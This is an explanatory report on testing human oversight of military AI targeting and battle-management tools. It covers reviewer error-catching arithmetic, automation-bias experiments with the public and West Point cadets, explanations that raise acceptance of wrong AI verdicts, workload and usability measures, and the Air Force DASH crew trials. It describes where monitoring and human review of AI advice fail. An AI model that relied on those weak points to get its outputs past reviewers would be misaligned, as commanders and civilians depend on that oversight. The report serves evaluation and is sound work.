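Designers can look for weak points in any of these arrangements before they build it. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) draws the decision cycles of the person and the software side by side, marks each point where information passes between them, and lists how that step could fail. In its invented example, software recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller. If the recommendation takes too long to understand, the controller may ignore it or follow it without understanding it.

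Larwood and colleagues then trace possible causes, such as unusual data or an output that changes whenever the input changes slightly. One of their remedies is to monitor operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. In a headquarters, this monitoring could identify an officer who approves every target within seconds. Analysts can use the method to find such problems early, but not to estimate how often they will occur.

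### How many errors a checker stops

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and an officer reviews them all. If she catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones, 10 get through. If she sees the same ambiguous image as the software, she may catch only 40 per cent, and 30 get through. She may also reject good recommendations. If she rejects 10 per cent of the 950 good ones, the unit loses 95 of them.

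With the higher catch rate, 865 recommendations go ahead and 98.8 per cent of them are right, compared with 95 per cent without a review. But the officer also rejects 95 good recommendations to remove 40 bad ones. The review is therefore worthwhile only if acting on a wrong recommendation is more than about 2.4 times as harmful as rejecting a good one, or almost five times as harmful with the lower catch rate. This condition is easy to meet when an error could kill a family and the unit could look for the target again an hour later, but harder to meet when a real launcher is about to fire on friendly troops.

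An evaluator might estimate the errors that get through by multiplying the software's 5 per cent error rate by the reviewer's 20 per cent miss rate, which gives 1 per cent, or 10 in 1,000. This works only if the reviewer catches the software's actual errors as often as she catches errors in general. The exact formula is:

P(both wrong) = P(software wrong) × P(reviewer misses the error, given that the software is wrong)

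The estimate is too low when the same images are hard for both the software and the reviewer, because their errors are then correlated. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 images are hazy, and the reviewer misses 65 per cent of the software's errors on hazy images but 15 per cent on clear ones. If the software's 50 errors were spread evenly across the images, 5 would be on hazy images and 45 on clear ones, and she would miss 10. But haze also makes the software more likely to err. If 45 of its errors are on hazy images and 5 on clear ones, she misses 30, even though her miss rate on each type of image is unchanged.

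To test the reviewer fairly, the evaluator should therefore use errors that the software really makes. If the evaluator planted errors at random among these images, the measured catch rate would be 80 per cent, but the rate in actual use would be 40 per cent.

A second reviewer looking at the same hazy picture would probably miss many of the same errors. A radar track could help more, because haze that hides a vehicle from a camera may not hide it from radar. This is a practical reason for the ICRC's advice to check outputs against another source, but that source has to be independent. If the software has matched the wrong radar track to the image, showing the officer that track will make the mistake look better supported.

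### A simulated minefield

These calculations treat each recommendation separately, but in many missions one decision affects the next. Singh and Szajnfarber simulated an uncrewed vehicle crossing a network of mined roads. A drone films the road ahead, and a person or an AI component judges whether it is clear. The person or the AI then chooses the next road, the vehicle moves, and the process repeats until the vehicle arrives. The AI is faster than the person but less consistent, with performance that varies greatly between terrains.

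The simulation compared human-only and AI-only versions with several combinations of the two. In one, the person had to approve the AI's classifications. In another, the AI could override the person when it disagreed and was more confident by a margin of 10 per cent. A third assigned each terrain to whichever had performed better on it. The simulation varied the terrain, the size of the map, the density of bombs and the confidence of the person and the AI, and measured travel time, path length, bombs hit and classification errors.

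Changing how the person and the AI worked together significantly changed the results, even when technical performance stayed the same. Some combinations produced results outside the range between the human-only and AI-only cases. As an invented example, suppose an AI correctly classifies 95 per cent of paved roads and 70 per cent of forest tracks, a person correctly classifies 85 per cent of each, and half the route is paved. The AI alone averages 82.5 per cent and the person alone averages 85 per cent. If the AI takes the paved roads and the person takes the tracks, they average 90 per cent. If they swap, they average 77.5 per cent, which is worse than either alone.

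Enlarging the map also greatly changed how some arrangements performed relative to others, even when bomb density and confidence stayed the same. An army that chose an arrangement based on tests in a small training area could therefore choose the wrong one for a longer route.

This simulation used coded rules in place of human participants. The simulated approver lowers its confidence threshold for accepting classifications after each correct AI decision and raises it by 20 per cent after the vehicle hits a bomb. In another arrangement, the simulated person becomes more suspicious with each consecutive road that appears clear. These rules are plausible, but Singh and Szajnfarber did not derive them from watching soldiers do the task, and different rules could change which arrangement does best. The statistical significance of the results doesn't resolve this, because researchers can run a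 simulation as often as they like, and with enough runs even a small difference becomes significant.

The simulation does support a more limited conclusion. If different plausible rules for human behaviour can lead to different results with the same AI, a tester can't infer from the AI's score alone how well the human and the AI will work together.

### Whether oversight worsens as systems improve

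A common argument is that human oversight deteriorates as a system becomes more reliable, because people stop checking something that is nearly always right. Liu and Xu mention a similar concern about over-reliance once a machine's accuracy exceeds human experience, but they give no measurements. The minefield simulation can't test this because its approver is designed to become more lenient after each correct answer.

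The argument can mean that reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors, or that more errors get through. These are different claims, as four cases of 1,000 recommendations show:

| Wrong recommendations | Share caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 10 |
| 20 | 40% | 12 |
| 10 | 40% | 6 |
| 10 | 0% | 10 |

Better software makes the outcome worse only in the second case, where errors fall by 60 per cent but the share the reviewer misses triples. Once the software makes only 10 errors, the outcome can't be worse than at the start, even if nobody checks.

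Reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. If each check takes two minutes and 50 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of errors will find one about every 50 minutes. If only 1 in 1,000 is wrong, she will find one about every 42 hours. An officer with other urgent work could then reasonably decide to check less carefully.

The share of errors a reviewer catches can also fall without any change in her attention. In the version of the hazy-image example where the software's errors are spread evenly, the reviewer catches 40 of 50. If retraining removes all 45 errors on clear images, the remaining five are all on hazy ones, where she catches 35 per cent. Her catch rate drops from 80 to 35 per cent, although she checks exactly as before, and the number of errors that get through falls from 10 to about 3. An evaluator who looked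 only at her catch rate might wrongly attribute the drop to automation bias.

A more reliable system can still cause more harm if commanders use it much more. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 5 per cent are wrong and the reviewer catches 80 per cent of the errors, so 10 get through. If a more reliable system makes 10,000 recommendations, 1 per cent are wrong and the reviewer catches only 40 per cent of the errors, 60 get through. This is a serious possibility for systems such as Maven, whose main attraction is the number of targets they can process.

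Only experiments with people can show how far vigilance falls, and these are difficult to run when the system is very reliable. If 1 recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, a researcher needs about 50,000 reviews to observe 50 errors. Planting extra errors shortens the experiment, but participants then see a less reliable system and may become more alert.

### Control through design

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that people control military AI mainly through its design, and that overriding it at the last moment is an unreliable safeguard. His example is a report that links a threat to a white van. A white van that soldiers then see may be harmless or full of explosives, so any rule for responding has to balance missed threats against attacks on civilians. Santoro thinks this balance should follow from doctrine and rules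 of engagement settled in advance, not from one person's judgement under stress.

He anticipates the objection that a soldier can read the context better than software. He replies that developers can in principle include contextual cues in a model if the cues are regular enough to guide a person. He adds that when a situation is too novel for a model, a person under extreme time pressure is unlikely to do better. He proposes that operators watch for signs that the whole system is failing instead of second-guessing individual decisions.

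The arithmetic in the checker example supports part of Santoro's case. Developers set the threshold that determines how many wrong recommendations reach the officer, and interface designers decide whether she can see a second source. If she sees only the software's picture, she lets 30 of 50 errors through. Santoro's case against override assumes an officer in this position, with no more information than the system has.

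But an officer sometimes has more information than the software. A patrol may have told her an hour ago that the van belongs to a clinic. In a novel situation, she may also be able to wait or send a drone for another look. Designers could give software the same option, but it would have to detect that the situation was unfamiliar. The Air Force's experimental targeting program would not have waited, because its confidence stayed high while it was mostly wrong.

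Monitoring the whole system also takes time to reveal a problem. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations a day and normally gets 5 wrong. If it gets 10 wrong one day, the operator has reason to suspect a fault, because chance alone would produce 10 or more errors on only about 3 per cent of days. But by then the unit may have acted on all 10, and the operator can count the errors only if someone has checked which recommendations were wrong. Reviewing individual recommendations might have prevented some of those actions, but monitoring is better at finding a fault that is not visible in any single image.

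Control through design also requires programmes to do the design work. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey, reported in October 2026, of officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the responsible AI tenets from a 2021 Pentagon memo. But four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but a programme that dropped individual review on Santoro's advice without arranging monitoring would have neither safeguard.

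The law limits how much designers can decide in advance. Under the rule the ICRC describes, an attacker has to weigh expected civilian harm against the concrete military advantage of a particular attack. Destroying a bridge might trap an enemy column in the morning but achieve almost nothing once the column has crossed. A designer can set an acceptable rate of false alarms months ahead, but someone still has to judge the military advantage of destroying the bridge on the day of the attack.

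## Controlled experiments on whether people catch the system's errors

The checker example assumed that an officer catches either 80 or 40 per cent of the software's errors. Experimenters can measure that share by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and comparing their answers with the correct ones. Because the experimenters choose when the advice is wrong, they can also check whether people reject good advice along with the bad.

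### First answer, advice, final answer

In the usual design, a participant studies an image, gives a first answer, sees the system's advice, and then gives a final answer. The first answer shows what the person would have decided alone, so the experimenter can tell someone who followed the advice from someone who had already reached the same conclusion.

In an invented example, an officer judges whether each of 100 images shows a launcher or a lorry. Her first answer is right on 80 images, and the tool's advice is right on 70.

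| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 56 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 7 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 7 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 6 |

The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the advice, here 75 of 100. The switch fraction is the share of disagreements in which she adopts the advice, here 13 of 38, or 34 per cent. Neither measure shows whether she was right to switch. A colleague with the same first answers and advice could also switch 13 times, but 12 times to right advice and once to wrong advice. Both officers would have the same switch fraction, but she would finish with 81 right answers and her colleague with 91.

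Researchers therefore also count how often people follow wrong advice and reject right advice. The officer ends up with the tool's wrong answer on 12 of the 30 images with wrong advice (40 per cent) and rejects right advice on 7 of 70 (10 per cent). But on six of those 12 images she had made the mistake before she saw the advice, so the tool can't have misled her. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment on how people's views of their own competence affect reliance, avoids this problem by measuring appropriate reliance only where the first answer and the advice differ.

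It uses two ratios that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out how to count them trial by trial:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

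The officer's RAIR is 7/14, or 0.5, and her RSR is 18/24, or 0.75. Someone who accepted all advice would have a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who ignored it all would have the reverse. Appropriate reliance requires both to be high.

Her catch rate, calculated as in the earlier arithmetic, is lower than her RSR of 0.75. The tool was wrong on 30 images, and she finished with the right answer on 18 of them, or 60 per cent. A commander who wants to know how many errors get through needs the catch rate, because it includes the mistakes she shared with the tool. The RSR is more useful to a designer who wants to know how often the advice leads her to abandon a right answer.

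Both ratios use only a few of the trials. If a participant sees 20 images and the advice is wrong on six, her RSR depends on at most six answers, so researchers need many participants to get a stable average.

The design may also make people look more careful than they would be at work. In the brigade's headquarters, the box is already on the screen when the officer first sees the image. In the experiment, she has to commit to an answer before she sees the box, which gives her a reason to examine the image and an opinion to defend. Some researchers show the advice from the start, but then they can't calculate either ratio.

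### Trust questionnaires

Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, so asking people how much they trust a system does not measure their reliance on it, though it is much easier than recording their decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, explains why the two can diverge. People may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, including when both are wrong. They may also distrust a system and still have to use it.

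*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between people's questionnaire scores and how often they agreed with the AI's advice, so the scores accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in agreement. Participants who drew on the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the system less, while those who used its explanations tended to report relying on it more. An evaluator who tried to raise the questionnaire score could therefore discourage people from looking at the evidence.

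Even a perfect correlation with agreement wouldn't solve the problem, because agreeing with wrong advice raises the agreement fraction as much as agreeing with correct advice.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn report the largest experiment of this kind on a military task. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants compared an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

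After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten more aircraft. In most rounds, a supposed team member then offered an identification, and the person could keep or change their first answer. In the other rounds, about one in nine, the person received no advice and could not change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. The researchers randomized these descriptions and whether the advice was right.

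Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the rate depended on people's AI background, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with an index combining knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. Their model predicts that the rate rises from 20 per cent at the lowest score to a peak of 25 per cent, then falls to 16 per cent at the highest score. They interpret this pattern as algorithm aversion among people who know nothing about AI, automation bias among those who know a little, and better judgement among those who know a lot.

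The curve doesn't establish this, because people at the peak may have accepted more good corrections as well as more bad ones. The top of the curve also depends on few people. Three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs to 1, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

Horowitz and Kahn give more direct evidence on judgement in an appendix. For participants who had done badly during practice, it compares switches that corrected an error with switches that introduced one. The share of corrections rose from about 50 per cent among those with little AI background to nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. Since the advice was right half the time, switching at random would have produced a share of about 50 per cent. The measure leaves out everyone who kept their first answer, so it shows only part of participants' reliance on the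 advice.

People who did well in the practice rounds were less willing to change their answers. With AI advice, those who got every practice round right switched about 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. This is sensible if practice scores reflect skill, but the average score was 2.65 out of 5, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Many participants could not do the task reliably even without a time limit. The experiment therefore mostly measured how people respond to advice when they are unsure of their own answer, whereas an image analyst's first answer would deserve more weight.

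### West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets training to become Army officers at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The main comparison covers only AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against the guide. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public sample did so in 9.0 per cent. The paper also gives modelled rates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent for the same behaviour. The two pairs of figures differ because they have different denominators:

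| | Public sample | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Trials in which people followed wrong advice | 143 | 20 |
| Share of all these trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Trials with wrong advice, if they were half the total | 796 | 258 |
| Share of trials with wrong advice | About 18% | About 8% |
| Modelled rate on wrong-advice trials | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The lower rates include trials with correct advice, in which nobody could have followed wrong advice. The higher rates are the relevant ones for an evaluator who wants to know how often an error misleads people. By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public sample. They did so in only 20 cases, so the estimate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for their modelled rate.

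Even the higher rates include trials in which the person's first answer was already wrong. If people did as well in the easier rounds as they did during practice, cadets started with a right answer in about 199 of their 258 wrong-advice trials, and the public sample in about 414 of 796. On that assumption, cadets changed a right answer after wrong advice about 10 per cent of the time and the public about 35 per cent, giving RSRs of roughly 0.90 and 0.65.

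Kahn and colleagues also report almost identical rates of algorithm aversion, 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. They conclude that both groups reject correct advice far more often than they follow wrong advice, and that whatever protected cadets from automation bias did not reduce their aversion. The trial counts suggest, however, that these rates measure something other than algorithm aversion.

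The cadets' "aversion" rate represents 229 trials. Only about 258 of their trials had correct advice, so the rate would mean they rejected correct advice almost 90 per cent of the time. But a person can reject correct advice only after giving a wrong first answer. Cadets were right 77 per cent of the time in practice, so they probably gave a wrong first answer in about 59 of those 258 trials. Most of the other "aversion" cases must be trials in which the cadet answered correctly, saw advice that agreed and kept the answer. This probably happened because the researchers defined following the advice as switching to it, which someone who already agrees cannot do.

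Correcting for this could change the comparison between the groups. Subtracting 229 from 258 leaves 29 trials in which cadets switched to correct advice, about half of the estimated 59 in which they needed to. The same calculation for the public gives 78 of 382, or about 20 per cent. If these estimates are right, cadets were better than the public at both accepting good corrections and rejecting bad ones. But the estimates are rough. If cadets had happened to receive correct advice in 248 trials instead of 258, the 29 would become 19. Counting the trials in which the first answer and the advice differed would settle the comparison.

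### What could explain the cadets' results

The paper suggests that military education and AI training may make officers better at judging advice. The cadets were also better at the task itself, averaging 77 per cent in practice against 52 per cent for the public sample, who were close to guessing. People who can recognise the aircraft have a good reason to reject a wrong identification, whatever they know about AI.

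The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. But five practice rounds with two possible answers measure skill only roughly. Someone who guesses will get at least four right about 19 per cent of the time, so the adjustment may have removed only part of the difference in skill. AI background and trust in AI also did not predict who followed wrong advice in that model, which weakens the case that AI training caused the difference. Cadets scored slightly higher than the public on trust, at 0.61 against 0.59, but were much less likely to follow wrong advice.

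Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when its testing was described as unfinished. The contrast is more dependable than the exact figures, because the paper's overall switching rates in this comparison are about half those in its summary tables. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded reasonably to the description, but both advisers were right equally often. The result shows that cadets respond to a claim about testing, which could be a weakness if a supplier makes the claim and nobody checks it.

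The two groups also took the survey three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because the task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. Experience with chatbots could still have changed how people treat AI advice. The public sample came from nine countries, while the cadets all came from one academy. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, for a small amount of course credit. They were students judging still pictures, with no operation under way and no consequences for a mistake.

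Neither experiment tested whether people notice targets that the software has missed, because the adviser always either gave an identification or was unavailable. An officer who assumes that an image is empty because the software drew no box on it also shows automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots were more prone to such errors of omission than inexperienced ones. Low error rates among students may therefore not carry over to experienced officers.

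To test this with the launcher tool, an evaluator could show two groups of officers images in which the detector misses a launcher, and give only one group the tool. If the officers without it found 60 per cent of these launchers and those with it found 20 per cent, the tool's failure to flag them would be causing officers to miss launchers they could otherwise find. Both groups need to see the same images because launchers that the detector misses may be harder for anyone to see.

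### Explanations

Researchers often propose improving oversight by having the system explain its advice, on the theory that a bad explanation will expose a bad recommendation. Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues (2026) tested this on a defence-like task in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*. Software looked for cyberattacks on drones, and 57 participants with some knowledge of AI decided whether its conclusions were right.

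One group saw only the verdicts. Another had a dashboard showing which readings had most influenced each verdict and what change would have reversed it. The last group could question a language model that drew on the same information. Everyone judged the same 20 alerts, which the researchers had chosen so that 14 verdicts were right and six were wrong.

| Measure | No explanation | Dashboard | Chat |
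|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Right final answers | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Explanations made people more accurate overall but more likely to accept wrong verdicts. With the chat tool, participants who began with the right answer kept it only 11 per cent of the time when the AI's verdict was wrong. Overall accuracy rose because 70 per cent of the AI's 20 verdicts were right, and the chat group scored about the same as if they had accepted them all.

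Average trust ratings were nearly the same for the dashboard (4.20) and chat (4.23), and participants found chat slightly more useful. A programme that chose an interface from these ratings would have picked the one whose users caught fewer errors. The groups had about 19 people each and their scores varied widely, so the size of the gap between dashboard and chat is uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers make uncertainty less noticeable than raw readings do, but they did not test that explanation separately.

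Experiments on civilian tasks have found smaller effects, mostly in the same direction. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain therefore came from people following correct advice more often, and there was no sign that they had become better at recognising errors.

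The same experiment compared a single combined recommendation with separate advice for each type of data. People overrode wrong advice measurably less often when the advice was separate. The ICRC is concerned about software that merges several analyses into one output, but showing the analyses separately may not be enough to make people question them.

The type of explanation also affects the result. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples led to a higher RAIR than explanations that listed influential features, but a lower RSR than no explanation. According to the review *Explain To Decide* (2023), Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR.

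These experiments give little support to the theory that explanations help people notice a system's errors. They are more consistent with people treating an explanation as another reason to agree with the system. That may be acceptable when the system is much more accurate than its users and its errors do little harm, but explanations are a poor safeguard when the system occasionally identifies the wrong target.

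### Confidence, time pressure and delayed results

A confidence score could help people more than an explanation if low scores go with wrong advice. Nguyen and colleagues removed that link by including wrong verdicts with high confidence and right ones with low confidence, so that participants couldn't rely on the score. Their results therefore apply to a poorly calibrated system. Raees and Papangelis report that showing the AI's uncertainty was one of the methods that had no effect on appropriate reliance, though they draw on civilian experiments.

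Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, showed confidence scores to half of the players in a naval game. Each player commanded five aircraft for up to seven minutes. One AI adviser recommended how many to send to defend the player's carrier, and another recommended how many to send against the enemy's carrier. The player had 30 seconds for each decision.

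The score in this game measured how strongly the adviser's trained policy favoured its chosen action, not how likely the action was to succeed. A badly trained adviser can strongly favour a bad move. With 13 players in each group, the experiment could detect only a large effect of showing the scores.

Its main finding is that players often failed to identify the decisions that had caused a failure. They learned their final result only after a series of decisions, and they changed their strategy more after a bad game than after a good one. They tended to blame one of the two advisers and then change decisions that had little to do with the problem.

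The rules of the game help explain why it is easy to blame the wrong adviser. An aircraft stays active for at most two minutes and cannot fly again. Suppose a player follows the attack adviser and sends four aircraft forward at the start. When the enemy reaches her carrier three minutes later, the defence adviser can offer her only one aircraft. She may blame the defence adviser for the damage and ignore its advice in the next game, although the mistake was to attack too early.

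Operators may learn less from experience in the field than participants did in the aircraft experiments, who were told immediately whether each practice answer was right. A headquarters may wait days to learn what a strike hit, and the result may depend on a detector, a ranking model and several people, so operators could lose trust in the wrong component. Investigators could trace the failure from a record of each component's output and each decision, but not from a general impression that the system did badly.

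The evidence on time pressure is weaker. In the experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, people switched their answers on AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave people seven seconds instead of ten, but they also hid one of the identifying features completely and always came last. The extra switching could reflect haste, missing information or fatigue. Following advice more often may also have been reasonable when nobody could see enough to check it. In the naval game, every player had the same 30 seconds, so the game provides no evidence on the effect of more time. A clean test would randomly vary the time limit while keeping the images equally clear.

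### Making people think before they accept

Raees and Papangelis found better results for methods that make people do some work before they accept advice, such as cognitive forcing, in which the interface makes users pause and think before they decide. Second opinions and explanations in the form of a logical argument also improved appropriate reliance. A poor first impression of the system made reliance worse.

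The review reports the direction of each effect and does not combine their sizes, so it can't show which method works best. Most of the 22 experiments concerned education, business or leisure. Twenty used novices, and seven used simulated AI systems. Nguyen and colleagues recommend adding cognitive forcing to drone-security tools, but their experiment did not include it.

A second opinion would also need the independence discussed earlier, because the tool's wrong advice can mislead the second officer too if she sees it before she answers.

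These methods take time. If the officer with 194 launcher alerts a day had to record her own answer before seeing each label, and this took 30 seconds, it would add 97 minutes to the six and a half hours she already spends checking. A designer might therefore require a first answer only for alerts that could lead directly to a strike, and for a random sample of the rest. The unit could also use those first answers to calculate RAIR and RSR from real work, once it had established which alerts were right.

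## Trials with military crews and measures of operator fit

Most participants in the reliance experiments were civilians or students who worked alone on a single task. A military crew divides the work among several people, who watch different screens, talk over the radio and sometimes fall behind. To find out whether a tool suits such a crew, evaluators give it to trained operators in a simulated operation. They then measure the operators' workload and situation awareness, their opinions of the tool, and how well the crew did its job.

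### Workload, awareness and usability

The usual measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA in the 1980s. After a task, the operator rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and her own performance on scales from 0 to 100. In the full version, she also weights the scales by choosing the more important one from each pair, but many evaluators use the unweighted average.

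A low score can mean that the tool has taken over some of the work, or that the operator has stopped doing it. Here are invented ratings from the officer in the earlier example, who can either check each launcher alert or approve it on the confidence score alone:

| Scale | Checks every alert | Approves on the score alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 75 | 20 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 10 |
| Time pressure | 85 | 25 |
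| Performance (100 = failure) | 30 | 20 |
| Effort | 75 | 20 |
| Frustration | 55 | 25 |
| Average | 55 | 20 |

Her workload score falls by 35 points because she no longer looks at the images. She rates her performance slightly higher because nobody has told her about the lorries she wrongly approved.

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Evaluators often measure it with a technique devised by the engineer Mica Endsley. They stop the simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask a few questions, such as "Where is the launcher nearest the bridge?" and "Where will the enemy column be in five minutes?" They compare the answers with the simulator's record.

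Blanking an operator's screens and asking her about the situation partly tests her memory. An officer with a good map display may not bother to memorise positions that she can look up in a second, so her score could fall although her decisions are no worse. Her score could also be too high if evaluators check her answers against the tool's display instead of the simulation. If the tool shows three launchers and the simulation contains four, they would mark "three" as correct, although the officer has misunderstood the battle by relying on her screen. Some evaluators leave the screens on and time the answers instead, which avoids the memory problem but gives a busy operator another task.

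Many evaluators measure usability with the System Usability Scale, which John Brooke wrote in 1986. Operators rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Odd-numbered statements are favourable, such as "I thought the system was easy to use", and even-numbered ones are unfavourable. The evaluator subtracts 1 from each favourable rating, subtracts each unfavourable rating from 5, and multiplies the sum of the results by 2.5 to get a score out of 100. An officer who answers 4 to every favourable statement and 2 to every unfavourable one gives the tool a score of 75.

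The score of 75 is not a percentage, and none of the ten statements is about whether the system's advice is right. The officer in the earlier example liked the redesigned launcher tool but still approved 80 of its 99 false alarms.

Evaluators can test an operator's understanding by asking her to predict what the tool will do. For example, they might show her a launcher half hidden by trees in fog and ask whether the tool will mark it. The choice of cases matters because someone who always predicts success, without understanding the tool, will score 90 per cent if it succeeds in 18 of 20 cases but only 50 per cent if it succeeds in 10. Even an operator who scores well may do worse on a night shift, when she has only seconds to remember that the tool has trouble in fog.

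Team performance is the closest of these measures to what a commander wants to know. For the launcher tool, it might be the share of launchers that the crew stopped before they fired and the number of lorries it struck by mistake. But the result depends on the crew and the setting as well as the tool, so a skilled crew can make a poor tool look good. A run with a four-person crew produces one result, not four, so a trial with three crews is very small however many people took part.

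### The 2024 framework and human readiness levels

In May 2024 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office announced four frameworks for testing AI: model testing, human-systems integration, systems integration and operational testing (CDAO, 2024). Measures of workload, awareness and usability belong in the human-systems integration test, where officers would see the launcher tool's alerts. The systems integration test would cover the tool's links to the radio and the map.

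Operator fit has its own framework, which gives testers a reason to examine it before the operational test, when changes such as moving an image beside an alert are still easy to make. According to the announcement, the frameworks are meant to build trust in AI-enabled systems. That is an odd aim for a tester, because a good test of a bad tool should reduce trust in it.

Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI*, argue that evaluators need to adapt traditional human-factors methods for AI because AI requires continued monitoring after deployment. For example, an officer may have learned that the launcher tool fails in fog. If an update makes the tool work in fog but fail in snow, her training is out of date even though the screen looks the same.

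Human readiness levels, which Browne and Bailey's proposal draws on, show how far a programme has got with this work. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society published them as a standard in 2021. The nine levels run parallel to the technology readiness levels:

- Levels 1 to 3 cover research on the people involved and the requirements that follow from it.
- Levels 4 to 6 cover trials of the design, from models and partial tasks to detailed simulations.
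- Levels 7 to 9 cover tests with representative users in the operational environment, approval, and monitored use in real operations.

A large gap between a component's levels on the two scales is a warning. If a detector has reached technology level 7 but human level 4, engineers have shown that the prototype works in the field, but no one has tried it with a crew in a realistic simulation.

### The first two DASH trials

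The US Air Force has published some results from a series of crew trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The participants are air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. The Air Force has divided command and control into 52 separate decisions, and each 2025 sprint covered one. Companies spent about two weeks in Las Vegas building software for that decision alongside the battle managers.

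The April 2025 sprint focused on identifying what a crew could do about something it had found, such as attack, rescue or resupply it. The press release *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the method. Battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools, then through similar scenarios with the new software. Their average decision time fell sevenfold with the software.

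Everyone did the unaided run first, so practice could account for part of the gain. Suppose a decision took seven minutes on the first attempt and would have taken five on a second without the software. If it took one minute with the software, the tool made the crew five times as fast, not seven. To separate the two effects, evaluators usually have half of the crews start with the tool. They also swap the scenarios between the aided and unaided runs, in case one scenario is easier.

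The colonel leading the project added that the software responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. These figures cover only the software's output, while the sevenfold cut applies to people and software together. The software could produce three times as many valid solutions without the crew choosing a better one.

He also said that machine errors were on par with human error. If he meant the error rate, the tools gave the crews many more errors to find. At a 20 per cent error rate, for example, a crew that writes 30 options has 6 bad ones, while software that generates 90 has 18. The crew may also find the software's errors harder to spot because it didn't write those options.

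In July 2025 the second sprint moved on to choosing the best weapon for a target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy on par with humans.

That is 300 solutions per problem. A crew that tried to read all 6,000 in the same hour would have 0.6 seconds for each, so in practice it would read only the top of the list. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that the software ranked its recommendations according to the commander's intent. The useful measure would therefore be how often the first few recommendations were sound. A tool with 290 good options and ten bad ones would be dangerous if the bad ones were at the top.

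Published accounts of the sprint's speed differ by a factor of 25:

| Source of the figure | What it compares | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project | Speed of recommendations | 16 times |
| Major General Robert Claude's timings | 16 minutes for a crew's set of plans, about 8 seconds for the software's | 120 times |
| Breaking Defense's calculation from the same timings | Plans per minute | 400 times |

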